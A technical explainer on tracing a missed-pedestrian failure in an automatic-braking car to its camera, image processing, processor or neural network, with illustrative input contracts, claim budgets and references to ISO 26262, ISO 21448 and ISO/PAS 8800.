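# Tracing errors to sensors, processors and other non-model components in a deep learning safety case

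## Faults, errors and failures in a system that contains a neural network

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples during training, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. Carmakers use such networks to recognise people, vehicles and signs in camera images. A sensor supplies the network's input, a processor executes the network, and other software acts on its output. Everything in the system except the trained network is a non-model component, including sensors, processors, image processing, compilers and communication links. When the system does something dangerous, engineers have to establish which part or combination of parts was responsible. The answer determines what they repair and how much of the argument for the system's safety still holds.

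Good test scores for the network settle only part of the safety case. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, a 2021 survey, treats safety as a property of a whole system and dependability as a property of a unit within it. A car can therefore be unsafe even if its network is dependable, meaning that the network has a low rate of wrong predictions in the conditions it will meet.

### One image, from lens to brake

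The example here is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, using a camera, a detection network, a tracker and an onboard processor. The car and its numbers are illustrative.

Light from the street passes through the windscreen and the lens and forms an image on the camera's sensor chip. The chip measures the brightness at each pixel and outputs a time-stamped raw frame thirty times a second. Image-processing software turns the raw frame into a colour picture, corrects the lens distortion, shrinks the picture to the network's input size and rescales the pixel values to the range used in training. A communication link carries the result to the processor's memory. The detection network, which a compiler has translated into instructions for the processor, computes a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A filter drops every box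 that scores below 0.5. The tracker, which is conventional software, matches the remaining boxes with those from earlier frames. After three matching frames, it sends the position and speed of a confirmed pedestrian to the brake controller, which calculates whether the paths of the car and the pedestrian will cross and, if so, sends the brake command.

The timing of an output matters as much as its content. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres per second. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, that leaves 13 metres, which the car covers in just over 0.9 seconds. Exposure, processing, detection, three frames of tracking and the build-up of brake pressure must all fit into that time.

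### Fault, error, failure

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, such as a dirty lens or a flipped bit in memory. An error is a wrong internal state or output, such as a missed detection. A failure is behaviour of the whole system that departs from its requirements, such as a car not braking when it should.

The terms fault, error and failure come from the study of dependable computing, where the standard account is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). On that account, a fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. For example, a dead patch of pixels in the corner of a camera chip has no effect until a pedestrian appears there. Many errors also disappear before they reach the outside of the system. If the network misses the pedestrian in one frame but finds them in the next three, the tracker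 confirms them a thirtieth of a second late, and the car travels an extra half metre but still stops in time. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) makes the same point about networks in highly automated driving: whether an error leads to a failure depends on the surrounding system and on how critical the situation is.

Whether an event counts as a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which the failure of one component reaches the next as an external fault. The same rule appears in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guidelines to ISO 26262, which is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. There, a component's failure is a fault of the larger item that contains it. The camera's supplier can therefore correctly call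 an event a failure when the carmaker, also correctly, calls it a fault. If the boundary is the whole car, only the missing brake command's effect on the road is a failure.

The table gives five invented ways for the car to miss the same pedestrian.

| Where it starts | Fault or limitation | First error | What reaches the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Condensation on the inner glass | A blurred image | No pedestrian |
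| Image processing | An update applies the wrong brightness scale | Pixel values outside the training range | No pedestrian |
| Network | Few training images of people half hidden by parked cars | A score of 0.3 on a sharp, correct image | No pedestrian |
| Processor | A flipped bit in the memory that holds the network's weights | A wrong intermediate value, then a score of 0.3 | No pedestrian |
| Timing | An overheated processor slows down and frames queue up | A correct box that is one second old | A pedestrian, too late |

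The tracker receives the same input in each of the top four rows, so an engineer who has only the list of detections cannot tell them apart. Nor can the engineer use the scores to distinguish a fault in the network from one in the processor. The bottom row is easy to overlook because every box in it is correct, but Sämann and colleagues count excessive computation time as an error, alongside missed and false detections.

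Some of these causes leave little evidence. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, following the standard's wording, defines a transient fault as one that occurs once and then disappears. The flipped bit may be gone as soon as the processor reloads the weights, so a mechanic who inspects the car the next morning may find nothing wrong with the memory. The condensation may have dried as well. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This definition is sensible because somebody has to judge the cause, often on incomplete evidence. They add that system failures often turn out to come from several faults present together.

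### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical products, defines it almost the same way but adds that the argument holds for a specific operating environment. For the braking car, the top-level claim might be that the risk of the car failing to brake for a pedestrian is acceptably low on city streets, in daylight and at speeds up to 50 km/h. Those conditions, in which the system is designed to work, are its operational design domain.

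Nobody can test such a claim directly and completely, so engineers divide it into smaller claims. One is that the camera delivers images of a stated sharpness and brightness. Another is that the network finds nearly all pedestrians in images of that quality. Further claims cover the tracker, the brake controller and the processor, which must compute what the network specifies within a set time. The last is that if every part meets its own claim, the original claim holds. Evidence such as test results, measured delays or chip failure rates supports each claim.

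The argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in a system that contains a neural network. Suppose the network finds 99.9 per cent of the pedestrians in 50,000 test images. That result supports a claim about the road only if the test images resemble those the camera will produce there. The evidence about the network therefore depends on non-model components, since a different lens or brightness scale weakens the argument even when the network's weights stay the same.

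ISO 26262 uses the term "safety case" more narrowly. In Ansys's restatement, the case argues that a product's safety goals are complete and that evidence from development shows they are met, though a manufacturer may extend it to matters beyond the standard. A car with a detection network needs that extension because the standard does not cover how well a fault-free network detects people.

Regulators now also rely on safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. In March the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in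 service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that vehicles must also carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant data. Most of the five rows of the table can be told apart only with a record from the moment of the error.

### Malfunction, and insufficiency without malfunction

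Automotive standards divide dangerous behaviour by whether something has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits ISO 26262 to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. The standard assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, such as a random chip failure, a programming mistake or a flaw in a circuit's design. Its guidelines exclude nominal performance, which is how well the system performs when everything works as designed. A third edition is in preparation, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* is already a working draft that will replace the 2018 text.

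Cars that must perceive their surroundings can be dangerous even when no part has failed. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers these cases. It attributes the hazardous behaviour to functional insufficiencies, which are limits of specification or performance. In the standard's own causal chain, a triggering condition, which is a specific circumstance in the traffic scene, activates an insufficiency in one element. That element then gives a deficient output, which contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either alone or together with deficient outputs from other elements. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

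Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, apply this chain to networks. Their example is a road sign that demands a stop but looks like nothing in the training data. The unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition, and the misread sign is the deficient output, an error in the vocabulary above. If the network happens to mistake the sign for another one that also demands a stop, the car stops and no hazard follows. (ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, adds a causal model for AI components.)

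ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can each apply to both sensors and neural networks. A camera with a cracked solder joint that drops every tenth row of pixels has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 applies. ISO 21448 applies if an undamaged camera's chip saturates when the sun is low behind the pedestrian, because this is a functional insufficiency. ISO lists the limited range of a sensor as a performance insufficiency and notes that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter for a camera. In a network, gaps in training are an insufficiency, while a flipped bit in the stored weights is a hardware malfunction. An investigator therefore has to find out which component the error started in and whether that component was broken.

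ISO 21448 acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults (faults of design or specification), but treats them separately because the remedies differ. For example, a cracked joint can be replaced, but replacing a working camera with another of the same model does not fix problems caused by low sun.

Dirt on the lens can fit more than one category. It is a fault in the sense of an abnormal condition of a component. ISO mentions a sensor blocked by ice as something that can lead to hazardous behaviour, and its overview assigns the effects of weather to both standards. Sämann and colleagues list dust, dirt and smashed insects on the lens under the network's lack of robustness, as disturbances that a better network would withstand. All these classifications are defensible. For a given car, the claims in its safety case can settle which one applies. If the claim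 is that a washer keeps the lens clear, a missed pedestrian behind a smear should be attributed to the washer. If the claim is that the network can handle smears over up to 5 per cent of the view, a pedestrian missed because of a 3 per cent smear should be attributed to the network.

### Two meanings of traceability

Safety engineers use "traceability" for two activities. In software standards, it means a recorded link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that address it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the typical link as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement the function implements. Such links help expose development mistakes. Code that nobody can trace to a requirement may be unnecessary or do something unwanted, and if a requirement has no code, the team has often forgotten it.

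Neural networks fit this scheme badly. Engineers use a network when they cannot break a task into steps small enough to program, so no line of code or single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a pedestrian with an umbrella". Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking such requirements instead to the training data, the network's architecture and the settings of the training run. They also want a description of the domain, divided into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, so that each training image has a stated reason for being included. In a footnote, they say it is also essential, though outside the scope of their paper, to link the dataset back to its sources, such as the calibration of the sensors and the version of their drivers.

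Traceability also means tracing an observed error back to its cause. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes algorithms that take the results of checks on a perception system and find the smallest set of faults that explains them. This backward tracing is the subject here, and it depends on the recorded links. If no requirement states how sharp an image must be, an investigator with a blurred frame cannot say whether the camera or the network failed to meet its requirements. If nobody recorded which driver version produced the training images, a later change in the driver will look like a weakness of the network.

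### What a wrong attribution costs

Attribution is the decision about which component or interaction caused a failure, together with the evidence for that decision. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the visible error is a poor guide to the repair because very different triggering conditions can produce the same deficient output but require different remedies. Their argument concerns causes within the network's development, but it applies at least as strongly when the possible causes include a lens and a processor.

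Suppose condensation caused the missed pedestrian, but the carmaker blames the network. The team gathers more images of pedestrians, retrains the network and sends the new weights to every car. Retraining doesn't stop the condensation, which forms again on the next damp morning. The team also has to repeat its tests, because the old results apply to the previous network and retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well.

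The opposite mistake is to blame the camera for an error the network made. The carmaker replaces the camera, ends the investigation and leaves the claim about the network unchanged, although the failure was evidence against it. Condensation from one bad seal affects only one car, but every car of the model has the same weights, so the network will miss a similar pedestrian in any of them.

How investigators classify a few disputed cases can determine whether a safety claim appears to hold. Suppose the safety case claims that the network misses at most 10 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters with adequate images, and the fleet reports 12 misses in 100,000. Investigators cannot agree whether the lens was dirty in five of the twelve. If they attribute all five to the lens, only seven misses are attributed to the network and its claim appears to hold, but the five count as evidence against the claim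 about the camera. If they attribute all five to the network, it has exceeded its limit.

An error can be traced to more than one component. ISO 21448 has a category for insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behaviour only in combination with those of other elements. In the braking car, for example, low sun might halve the contrast of the image, and the network might be weak on low contrast. ISO 26262 has a category for a single root cause that makes several elements fail, such as a hot enclosure that adds noise to the camera's image and slows the processor. Blaming only the camera in the low-sun case would leave the network weak in fog, which also lowers contrast. The camera would still lose pedestrians against the light if only the network were blamed.

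## Setting the boundary of the model and dividing the safety claims

Engineers have to decide where the network ends and what each part must deliver before anyone can attribute a missed pedestrian to the network or to another component. An investigator can then compare the record of a failure with written limits. If the boundary is still undecided after a crash, each supplier has a reason to draw it so that the fault lies with someone else.

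### Where the network ends

Published methods draw the boundary in different places. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage procedure for building the safety case of a machine learning component, defined as a model deployed on its intended hardware and software. When the procedure reaches the network's own requirements, the scope narrows to the model as a mathematical function. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) includes the training data, the architecture, the trained model and the post-processing that compensates for the model's mistakes. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a stop-sign detector and also includes the image processing that prepares the camera's frames.

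These differences affect where an investigator places a fault. A flipped bit in the processor's memory is a fault inside the component as AMLAS defines it, but Burton leaves faults of the execution platform to conventional functional safety. A wrong brightness scale is a fault inside the "AI system" of the stop-sign example, even if the trained network is unchanged.

The narrowest boundary is the most useful for tracing errors. It treats the network as a fixed function that turns pixel values into bounding boxes and scores. Anyone with the weights and the recorded pixels can compute what the function should have produced and compare it with what the car produced. By this definition, anything that alters the pixels before they reach the network, or the arithmetic performed on them afterwards, is outside the network.

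AMLAS supplies much of the structure around that function. Its top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. This rests on an explicit assumption that those requirements are the right ones, which the safety case for the whole system must support. The argument then divides into development and deployment. For deployment, engineers check that the hardware suits the model, log the erroneous inputs and outputs they expect, and monitor the assumptions while the system runs. AMLAS also calls for evidence that the test platform sufficiently represents the one in the product, but it does not develop that claim, which the safety case for the braking car needs to make separately.

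*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake similar to the running example. AMLAS calls for 34 items of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the design domain was minimal. SMIRK runs in a simulator, so the safety case contains no evidence about a real lens or a car's processor.

### The claims for the braking car

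The table divides the car's safety argument into five claims. All the limits are illustrative. An encounter is one occasion when the car must brake for a pedestrian, and the input contract is the list of measurable properties that a frame must have when it reaches the network.

| Claim | What it states | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | On frames that meet the input contract, the verified network finds the pedestrian | At most 10 misses in 100,000 encounters |
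| Sensor chain | Frames reach the network in a state that meets the contract, or the chain reports that they do not | At most 2 encounters in 100,000 spoiled without a report |
| Computation | The car's processor reproduces the verified network's scores to within 0.01 and box edges to within 1 pixel, or reports a fault | At most 0.1 encounters in 100,000 with a larger, unreported deviation |
| System | The tracker and brake controller act correctly on correct detections, and the car enters a safer mode after a report | At most 1 failure in 100,000 encounters |
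| Assignment | Investigators assign every failure to one of the claims above, to an interaction or to "unknown" | No failure without an entry |

Burton writes the network's part as an implication. If A(x) means that input x meets the assumptions, N(x) is the network's output and G is the guarantee, the contract is

A(x) ⇒ G(x, N(x)).

The implication requires nothing of the network when A(x) is false. Burton notes that a separate argument must show that the assumptions hold during operation, and the sensor claim serves that purpose here. For every frame, either A(x) holds or the car receives a report. If A(x) holds, the network's output is good enough and the processor reproduces it. If the car receives a report, it enters a safer mode, for example by slowing down and warning the driver. So if the claims fit together without gaps, the car can fail to brake when it should only if at least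 one of the claims fails.

Adding the limits gives an upper bound of 13.1 failures per 100,000 encounters. The bound holds even if failures in different parts tend to coincide, because an encounter in which two parts fail counts as one failure.

The claims can easily leave gaps between them. Suppose the verified network gives a pedestrian a score of 0.505, but the car's processor computes 0.497, below the filter's threshold of 0.5. The network has detected the pedestrian and the processor is within its tolerance, yet the filter drops the box. Engineers can close this gap by counting a pedestrian as detected in verification only if the score is at least 0.51, to allow for the processor's error. They test the computation claim by running the same frames on the car's processor and on a reference computer.

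The "interaction" entry is for failures that no single claim explains. For example, a frame may be almost too dark and almost too blurred but still within both limits, when the network has only passed tests with one of these problems at a time. Fault trees, which trace a hazard back to combinations of faults, can expose some of these cases before release.

A miss whose cause is unknown must still count toward the car's total, even though it isn't attributed to any component. If investigators record the five disputed misses in the fleet described earlier as unknown, all 12 misses stay in the car's total, but the record can't show whether the network stayed within its limit of 10.

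### A sample input contract

Hawkins distinguishes a semantic input space, which describes the scenes the car may meet, from a syntactic one, which describes the data, such as image size and resolution. The design domain covers the semantic side, while the input contract covers the syntactic side and adds limits on image quality. In the stop-sign example, the image-processing stage might reject frames that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels. The network's developers may then assume that such frames never reach it, and a rejection can trigger a safe state in the vehicle.

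Here is an illustrative contract for the braking car.

| Property | Limit | Basis for the limit | Check in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | At most 2 per cent of pixels in the road area fully white or fully black | Tests with progressively worse exposure | Brightness count for every frame |
| Blur | Sharp edges spread over at most 3 pixels | Tests with progressively stronger blur | Edge width, averaged over one second |
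| Frame age | At most 0.1 seconds from exposure to the start of the network's computation | Time available before braking | Camera time stamp against the processor's clock |
| Calibration error | At most 0.2 degrees between the camera's assumed and actual direction | Effect on the estimated distance | Apparent position of the horizon over several minutes |

The limits on exposure and blur come from the network's measured tolerance. Engineers degrade test images step by step until the network no longer meets its claim. In Hawkins's example, the developers added artificial haze to images of stop signs. Up to a haze level of 0.5, the chosen model kept a mean average precision, which combines missed, false and misplaced boxes into one score, of at least 0.90. A contract should set limits stricter than the measured tolerance because the check in the car can be wrong. If the network tolerates edges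 3.5 pixels wide and the check can be wrong by half a pixel, the limit is 3 pixels.

The time budget determines the maximum age of a frame. The car in the running example has 0.93 seconds. Suppose brake pressure takes 0.4 seconds to build up, tracking over three frames takes 0.1 and computation takes 0.05. A reserve of 0.28 seconds allows for about eight missed frames. That leaves 0.1 seconds for the frame's age. However, checking a frame's age depends on two clocks. If the camera's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead, a stale frame can look fresh, so the processor also has to compare the clocks regularly.

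The calibration limit comes from geometry, because the tracker estimates a pedestrian's distance from the angle of their feet below the horizon. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a pedestrian 25 metres away, that angle is 3.2 degrees. If the camera has tilted by 0.2 degrees, the angle can appear to be 3.0 degrees, and the tracker places the pedestrian at 1.4 / tan(3.0°), or about 26.7 metres. The car then brakes 1.7 metres late, which uses up 0.12 seconds of the reserve and leaves time for fewer than five missed frames. Calibration also affects the network directly. Hawkins requires training images to reflect the vehicle's camera type and mounting position.

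This check is slow. After the camera is knocked, the car may drive for several minutes before the horizon estimate settles, and any pedestrian missed in that time counts towards the two unreported violations that the sensor claim allows.

It is tempting to make the contract strict. Burton measures the network's failure rate only over inputs that meet the assumptions:

failure rate = (inputs that meet A but violate G) / (inputs that meet A).

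Suppose the network misses 30 pedestrians in 100,000 test encounters, 25 of them in the 10,000 encounters with the most blur. If the contract excludes those 10,000, the network has 5 misses in 90,000, or 5.6 per 100,000, and meets its limit. But the camera still delivers the blurred frames, so the car is safer only if the sensor chain reports them and the car responds in time. Even then, a car that enters its safer mode in a tenth of encounters may be of little use. The safety case must therefore also state how often frames will violate the contract.

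To make the contract harder to abuse, engineers should fix its limits before they see the final test results and use the same automatic check to judge frames in testing and on the road. If reviewers examine only the images in which the network missed someone, they will find some of them "too blurred", though they might have accepted equally blurred images in which the network succeeded.

### Rain on the lens

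The design domain given earlier does not mention rain. Suppose the carmaker extends it to rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour. The camera's specification covers the glass in front of the lens and states that drops will obscure at most 5 per cent of the view when the wiper is running in such rain.

If drops obscure 3 per cent of the camera's view and the network misses a pedestrian, the camera has still met its specification. As with the smears described earlier, the written limits determine whether the network or the system's designers were responsible for coping with the drops. If the input contract allows drops to cover up to 5 per cent of the view, the miss counts against the network. If it allows only 2 per cent, the sensor chain should have reported the frame and the car should have slowed.

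Perhaps nobody built a check for drops because the camera's supplier worked to a limit of 5 per cent and the network's developers to a limit of 2 per cent. Each met its own document, so the mistake lies in the system's specification. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an analysis method based on ISO 21448, distinguishes such specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies, such as an object detector with too low a detection rate. Retraining the network might help in this case, but the carmaker would first have to correct the mismatch between the documents.

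Now suppose a worn wiper leaves drops over 20 per cent of the view in the same rain. The sensor chain is outside its specification, so the drops are a sensor fault however the network processes them. If the chain reports the problem and the car slows in time, no failure follows. If it doesn't report the problem, the sensor claim has failed, and both the wiper and the check that should have detected the drops need repair.

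When rain falls at 30 millimetres an hour, the car is outside its design domain, though its camera may be working correctly. The system should have recognised the conditions and restricted its operation. AMLAS gives a similar example, in which a car approved for daylight measures the light level and returns control to the driver when the light is too low.

Rain also reduces the time the network has. On a wet road the car might brake at 5 metres per second squared instead of 8. From 50 km/h it then needs 19.3 metres to stop, which leaves 5.7 metres, or 0.41 seconds, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. Brake pressure takes 0.4 seconds to build up, so no improvement to the network can make the car stop in time. At 40 km/h the car has 1.14 seconds, so the system's design should include a lower speed limit in rain.

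Hawkins makes the network responsible for handling most weather. The stop-sign detector must maintain a mean average precision of 0.90 across four levels of rain, four of fog and several angles of glare. The collected images contained too little heavy rain, so the developers used a generative model to add synthetic rain. This is a reasonable way to fill a dataset, but it supports a claim about this car only to the extent that the synthetic rain resembles drops on its windscreen.

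### Causes and claims under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and keeps their division between malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. According to ISO, it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. ISO already lists the document for revision.

Clause 6.7 covers error concepts, fault models and causal models. It contains a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root cause classes and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Engineers use the causal model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

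Burton's earlier causal model resembles the ISO 21448 chain, but it adds the causes of the insufficiency, such as too few training images, and post-processing that may compensate for an erroneous output. Burton notes that similar chains start with software or hardware faults in the execution platform.

The type of root cause alone does not identify the claim that failed. A programming mistake is always a systematic fault, but it violates the sensor claim if it is in the image processing and the computation claim if it is in the compiler. Low sun can put a frame outside the contract even though nothing has broken. The record of a failure therefore needs to include both the claim and the type of cause. The carmaker can use the claim to identify which evidence to re-examine, and the type of cause to help decide whether to replace a part, correct a design or collect more data.

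According to Hawkins's summary of the specification, each refined requirement on an AI system must trace back to a safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible root cause of an insufficiency. If the AI system meets its requirements over only part of its input space, developers must tell those responsible for the surrounding system. For the braking car, that notice would be the input contract. Developers must also evaluate differences between the development environment and the target execution environment, and the computation claim begins with this evaluation.

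### Linking the car's requirement to the network's

None of this explains why the network is allowed to miss 10 pedestrians in 100,000 rather than 50. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe in *The missing link* that existing safety cases stated requirements for the vehicle and performance figures for the network, with little to connect them. Their template, ISCaP, connects the two with probabilities.

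The top claim limits the probability of a crash caused by a misperception, a perception output that differs from the truth. Engineers divide this limit among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving scenario in which a wrong action leads to a crash and the sequence of misperceptions that would cause that action. For the braking car, the scenario might be a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, and the sequence a run of missed detections long enough to use up the reserve. The rest of the limit covers crashes that fit no listed pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios as a possible source for this remainder, since it accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6 per cent.

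For each pattern the limit is a product:

crash rate from pattern = exposure to scenario × misperception rate in scenario × chance of a crash given both.

The misperception rate is a weighted sum over conditions such as rain, glare or the colour of clothing. Salay and colleagues call these "perception-only" conditions because they make misperception more likely without constraining how the vehicle drives.

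Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in this way once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that it rains in a tenth of these encounters. The network misses 5 pedestrians per 100,000 encounters in dry weather and 50 in rain. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 per 100,000, just under the limit of 10. If we cautiously assume that every miss leads to a crash, the car has one such crash in about 10.5 million hours. Rain accounts for a tenth of the encounters but more than half of the misses, so improving detection in rain would reduce the risk most.

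The calculation assumes that every other component operates as designed. Salay and colleagues state this assumption and say that engineers can replace it with a camera failure rate, which they must then include in the claims. With 2 unreported camera faults per 100,000 encounters, the total for the example becomes 11.5. Listing camera faults separately keeps them from being hidden in the network's error budget or left out of the safety case.

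The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because a detector processes one frame at a time. This step depends on whether errors in successive frames are independent. If the network misses a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If the cause is a dark coat against a dark wall, it persists from frame to frame, and the probability may be close to 5 per cent. Salay and colleagues similarly distinguish between errors caused by precipitation, which they treat as independent, and errors caused by a reflective car body, which recur. Drops that stay on a windscreen would cause errors more like those from the car body.

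Test results also carry sampling error. For an observed rate m in N frames, ISCaP adds a margin of z√(m(1 − m)/N), with z = 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. If engineers find 20 hazardous misses in 100,000 rainy frames, the observed rate is 2 in 10,000 and the upper limit they can claim is about 3.2 in 10,000. The formula is misleading when misses are very rare. With no misses, it gives a margin of zero, whereas an exact calculation at 95 per cent confidence gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the true rate.

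The template's structure depends on the perception task and hardly at all on the chosen network, so after retraining, engineers mainly have to recompute the frame-level rates.

### Image quality that no list captures

An input contract can only list properties that somebody thought of. A reflection of the dashboard on the windscreen may hide a pedestrian in a frame that is sharp, well exposed, recent and correctly calibrated. The sensor claim can then hold even though the picture is useless, and if such cases are common, the division of claims begins to look arbitrary.

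The division can still work when the contract is incomplete if the safety case includes a default rule. Under this rule, a miss on a frame that met the contract counts against the network, even if an engineer later finds the image poor. This is harsh on the network's developers, but it ensures that a safety claim still covers problems the contract doesn't list. It also gives the developers a reason to propose new limits, such as one on reflections, which then apply to later frames.

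A car can also carry an out-of-distribution monitor, as SMIRK does, which raises an alarm when an input looks too different from the training data. It doesn't need a list of defects and might react to the dashboard reflection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes why its alarm is hard to interpret. The data may have shifted because a camera produces blurred images, a sensor's mounting vibrates or there is more fog than the designers expected. The design domain also contains regions that the network never learned properly, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. An alarm about that sign points to a weakness in the network, even though the camera works perfectly.

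The monitor is more useful as a supplement to the contract than as a replacement for it. When a frame violates the contract, the investigator starts with the sensor chain. When the frame meets the contract but the monitor raises an alarm, the cause could be an unfamiliar scene or an unlisted image defect, and someone has to look at the frame to tell which.

Probabilistic models do not need the contract. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) treats the sensor and the network as one block. For each true state of the vehicle, the block gives the probability of each estimate, calculated from recorded images. The paper applies this method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images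 and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, the worst-case probability of straying too far was 0.030 over two periods of bright light and 0.551 over two periods of darkness. A single model built from both sets of images gave 0.307, which is too high for bright light and too low for darkness.

Watson and colleagues point out that contract-based methods cannot quantify safety when the contract is not met. A contract that admitted only bright images would give no figure for the dark taxiway, whereas their model gives 0.551. But one cannot tell from this figure whether the camera recorded too little light or the network had learned too little from dark images. For the braking car, such a model would be a good way to estimate the total risk and check the sum of the separate limits, but it cannot replace those limits for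 finding where a miss originated.

### Networks that drive directly from images

The claims above assume a detector that outputs boxes and a tracker that uses them. Some newer systems have no such internal boundary. One network receives the camera images and outputs driving actions, so an investigator has no list of detections to inspect.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, which takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and produces driving actions with a written commentary. The case includes the camera as part of the context, and one of its goals is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly. The branches developed in detail require the system to reject dangerous instructions and accept safe ones. These branches are divided by situation and manoeuvre,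 such as being at an intersection, overtaking or reversing, rather than by internal component.

That structure suits the hazard Yu and colleagues study, but it would give little help with a fogged lens, because a fogged lens and a badly trained network would both violate the goal about processing the camera's information. The difference has mattered little in practice so far because SimLingo drives in a simulator, where no real lens can fog. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies in perception to future work. On a real car, engineers would need to divide the goal into one claim about the frames the camera delivers and another about what the network does with them.

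The model's outer boundaries can still be drawn in such a system. Pixels enter at a known point, so an input contract still applies, and a reference computer can reproduce the network's output from recorded inputs. If the inputs met the contract and the output matched the reference, a failure to brake is attributed to the network.

The linking argument is weakened more, because Salay and colleagues count misperceptions of objects, and a network that outputs only steering and braking doesn't report any objects. Its guarantee has to be about driving, for example that the car brakes in time in all but 10 of 100,000 encounters. Engineers must then set the limits on blur or frame age by testing the whole system while it drives, because a small change in one action alters every image that follows. Borg and colleagues already argue for such tests in systems with a separate detector, since many safety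 violations cannot be found by testing the model alone.

Engineers can also no longer tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them but did not brake. A SimLingo comment that mentions a pedestrian is a useful clue, but it is another output of the same network, and whatever produced it may not have influenced the braking. Before using the comment to attribute an error, engineers would have to show that removing the pedestrian from the image changes both the comment and the action.

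## Tracing a hazard back to possible faults in each component

The safety case for the braking car limits how often each part may fail, but it does not list how the parts could fail. Engineers make that list during design by starting from a hazard, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian, and working backwards to the components that could cause it.

### Failure modes and fault trees

Engineers usually prepare for this by working forwards. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list how each component could go wrong and follow the consequences up to the whole car. The German car industry association's guide, VDA (2025), divides the work into seven steps, from planning to documentation. In the fifth, engineers rate each malfunction for its severity, its frequency and the chance of detecting it. For the car's camera, one malfunction would be an obstructed view, with dirt and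 condensation as causes and a missed pedestrian as the effect. A supplementary analysis, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), rates how often a malfunction occurs while customers are using the car and how well the car can detect it. The supplement is needed for dirt because factory tests can't detect dirt that gets on the lens a year later.

VDA warns that FMEA cannot guarantee a complete list of possible faults, since it covers only what the engineers know about the system at the time. Engineers may also leave out components that look harmless. ISO 26262 rates low-risk functions "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) points out that image preprocessing units and AI accelerators often have this rating. In its example, perception software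 wrongly reports that a road is suitable for hands-off driving. The ISO 26262 analysis rated the function QM because the driver remains responsible, but an analysis under ISO 21448 found a risk of severe injury that needed further assessment.

A fault tree starts from the hazard, which engineers call the top event. Below it, an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists, among other hazards, a perception response too slow for the car to brake or steer in time. The top event for the braking car should therefore be "the car does not brake in time for a pedestrian", so that the tree can include a processor that delivers correct boxes too late.

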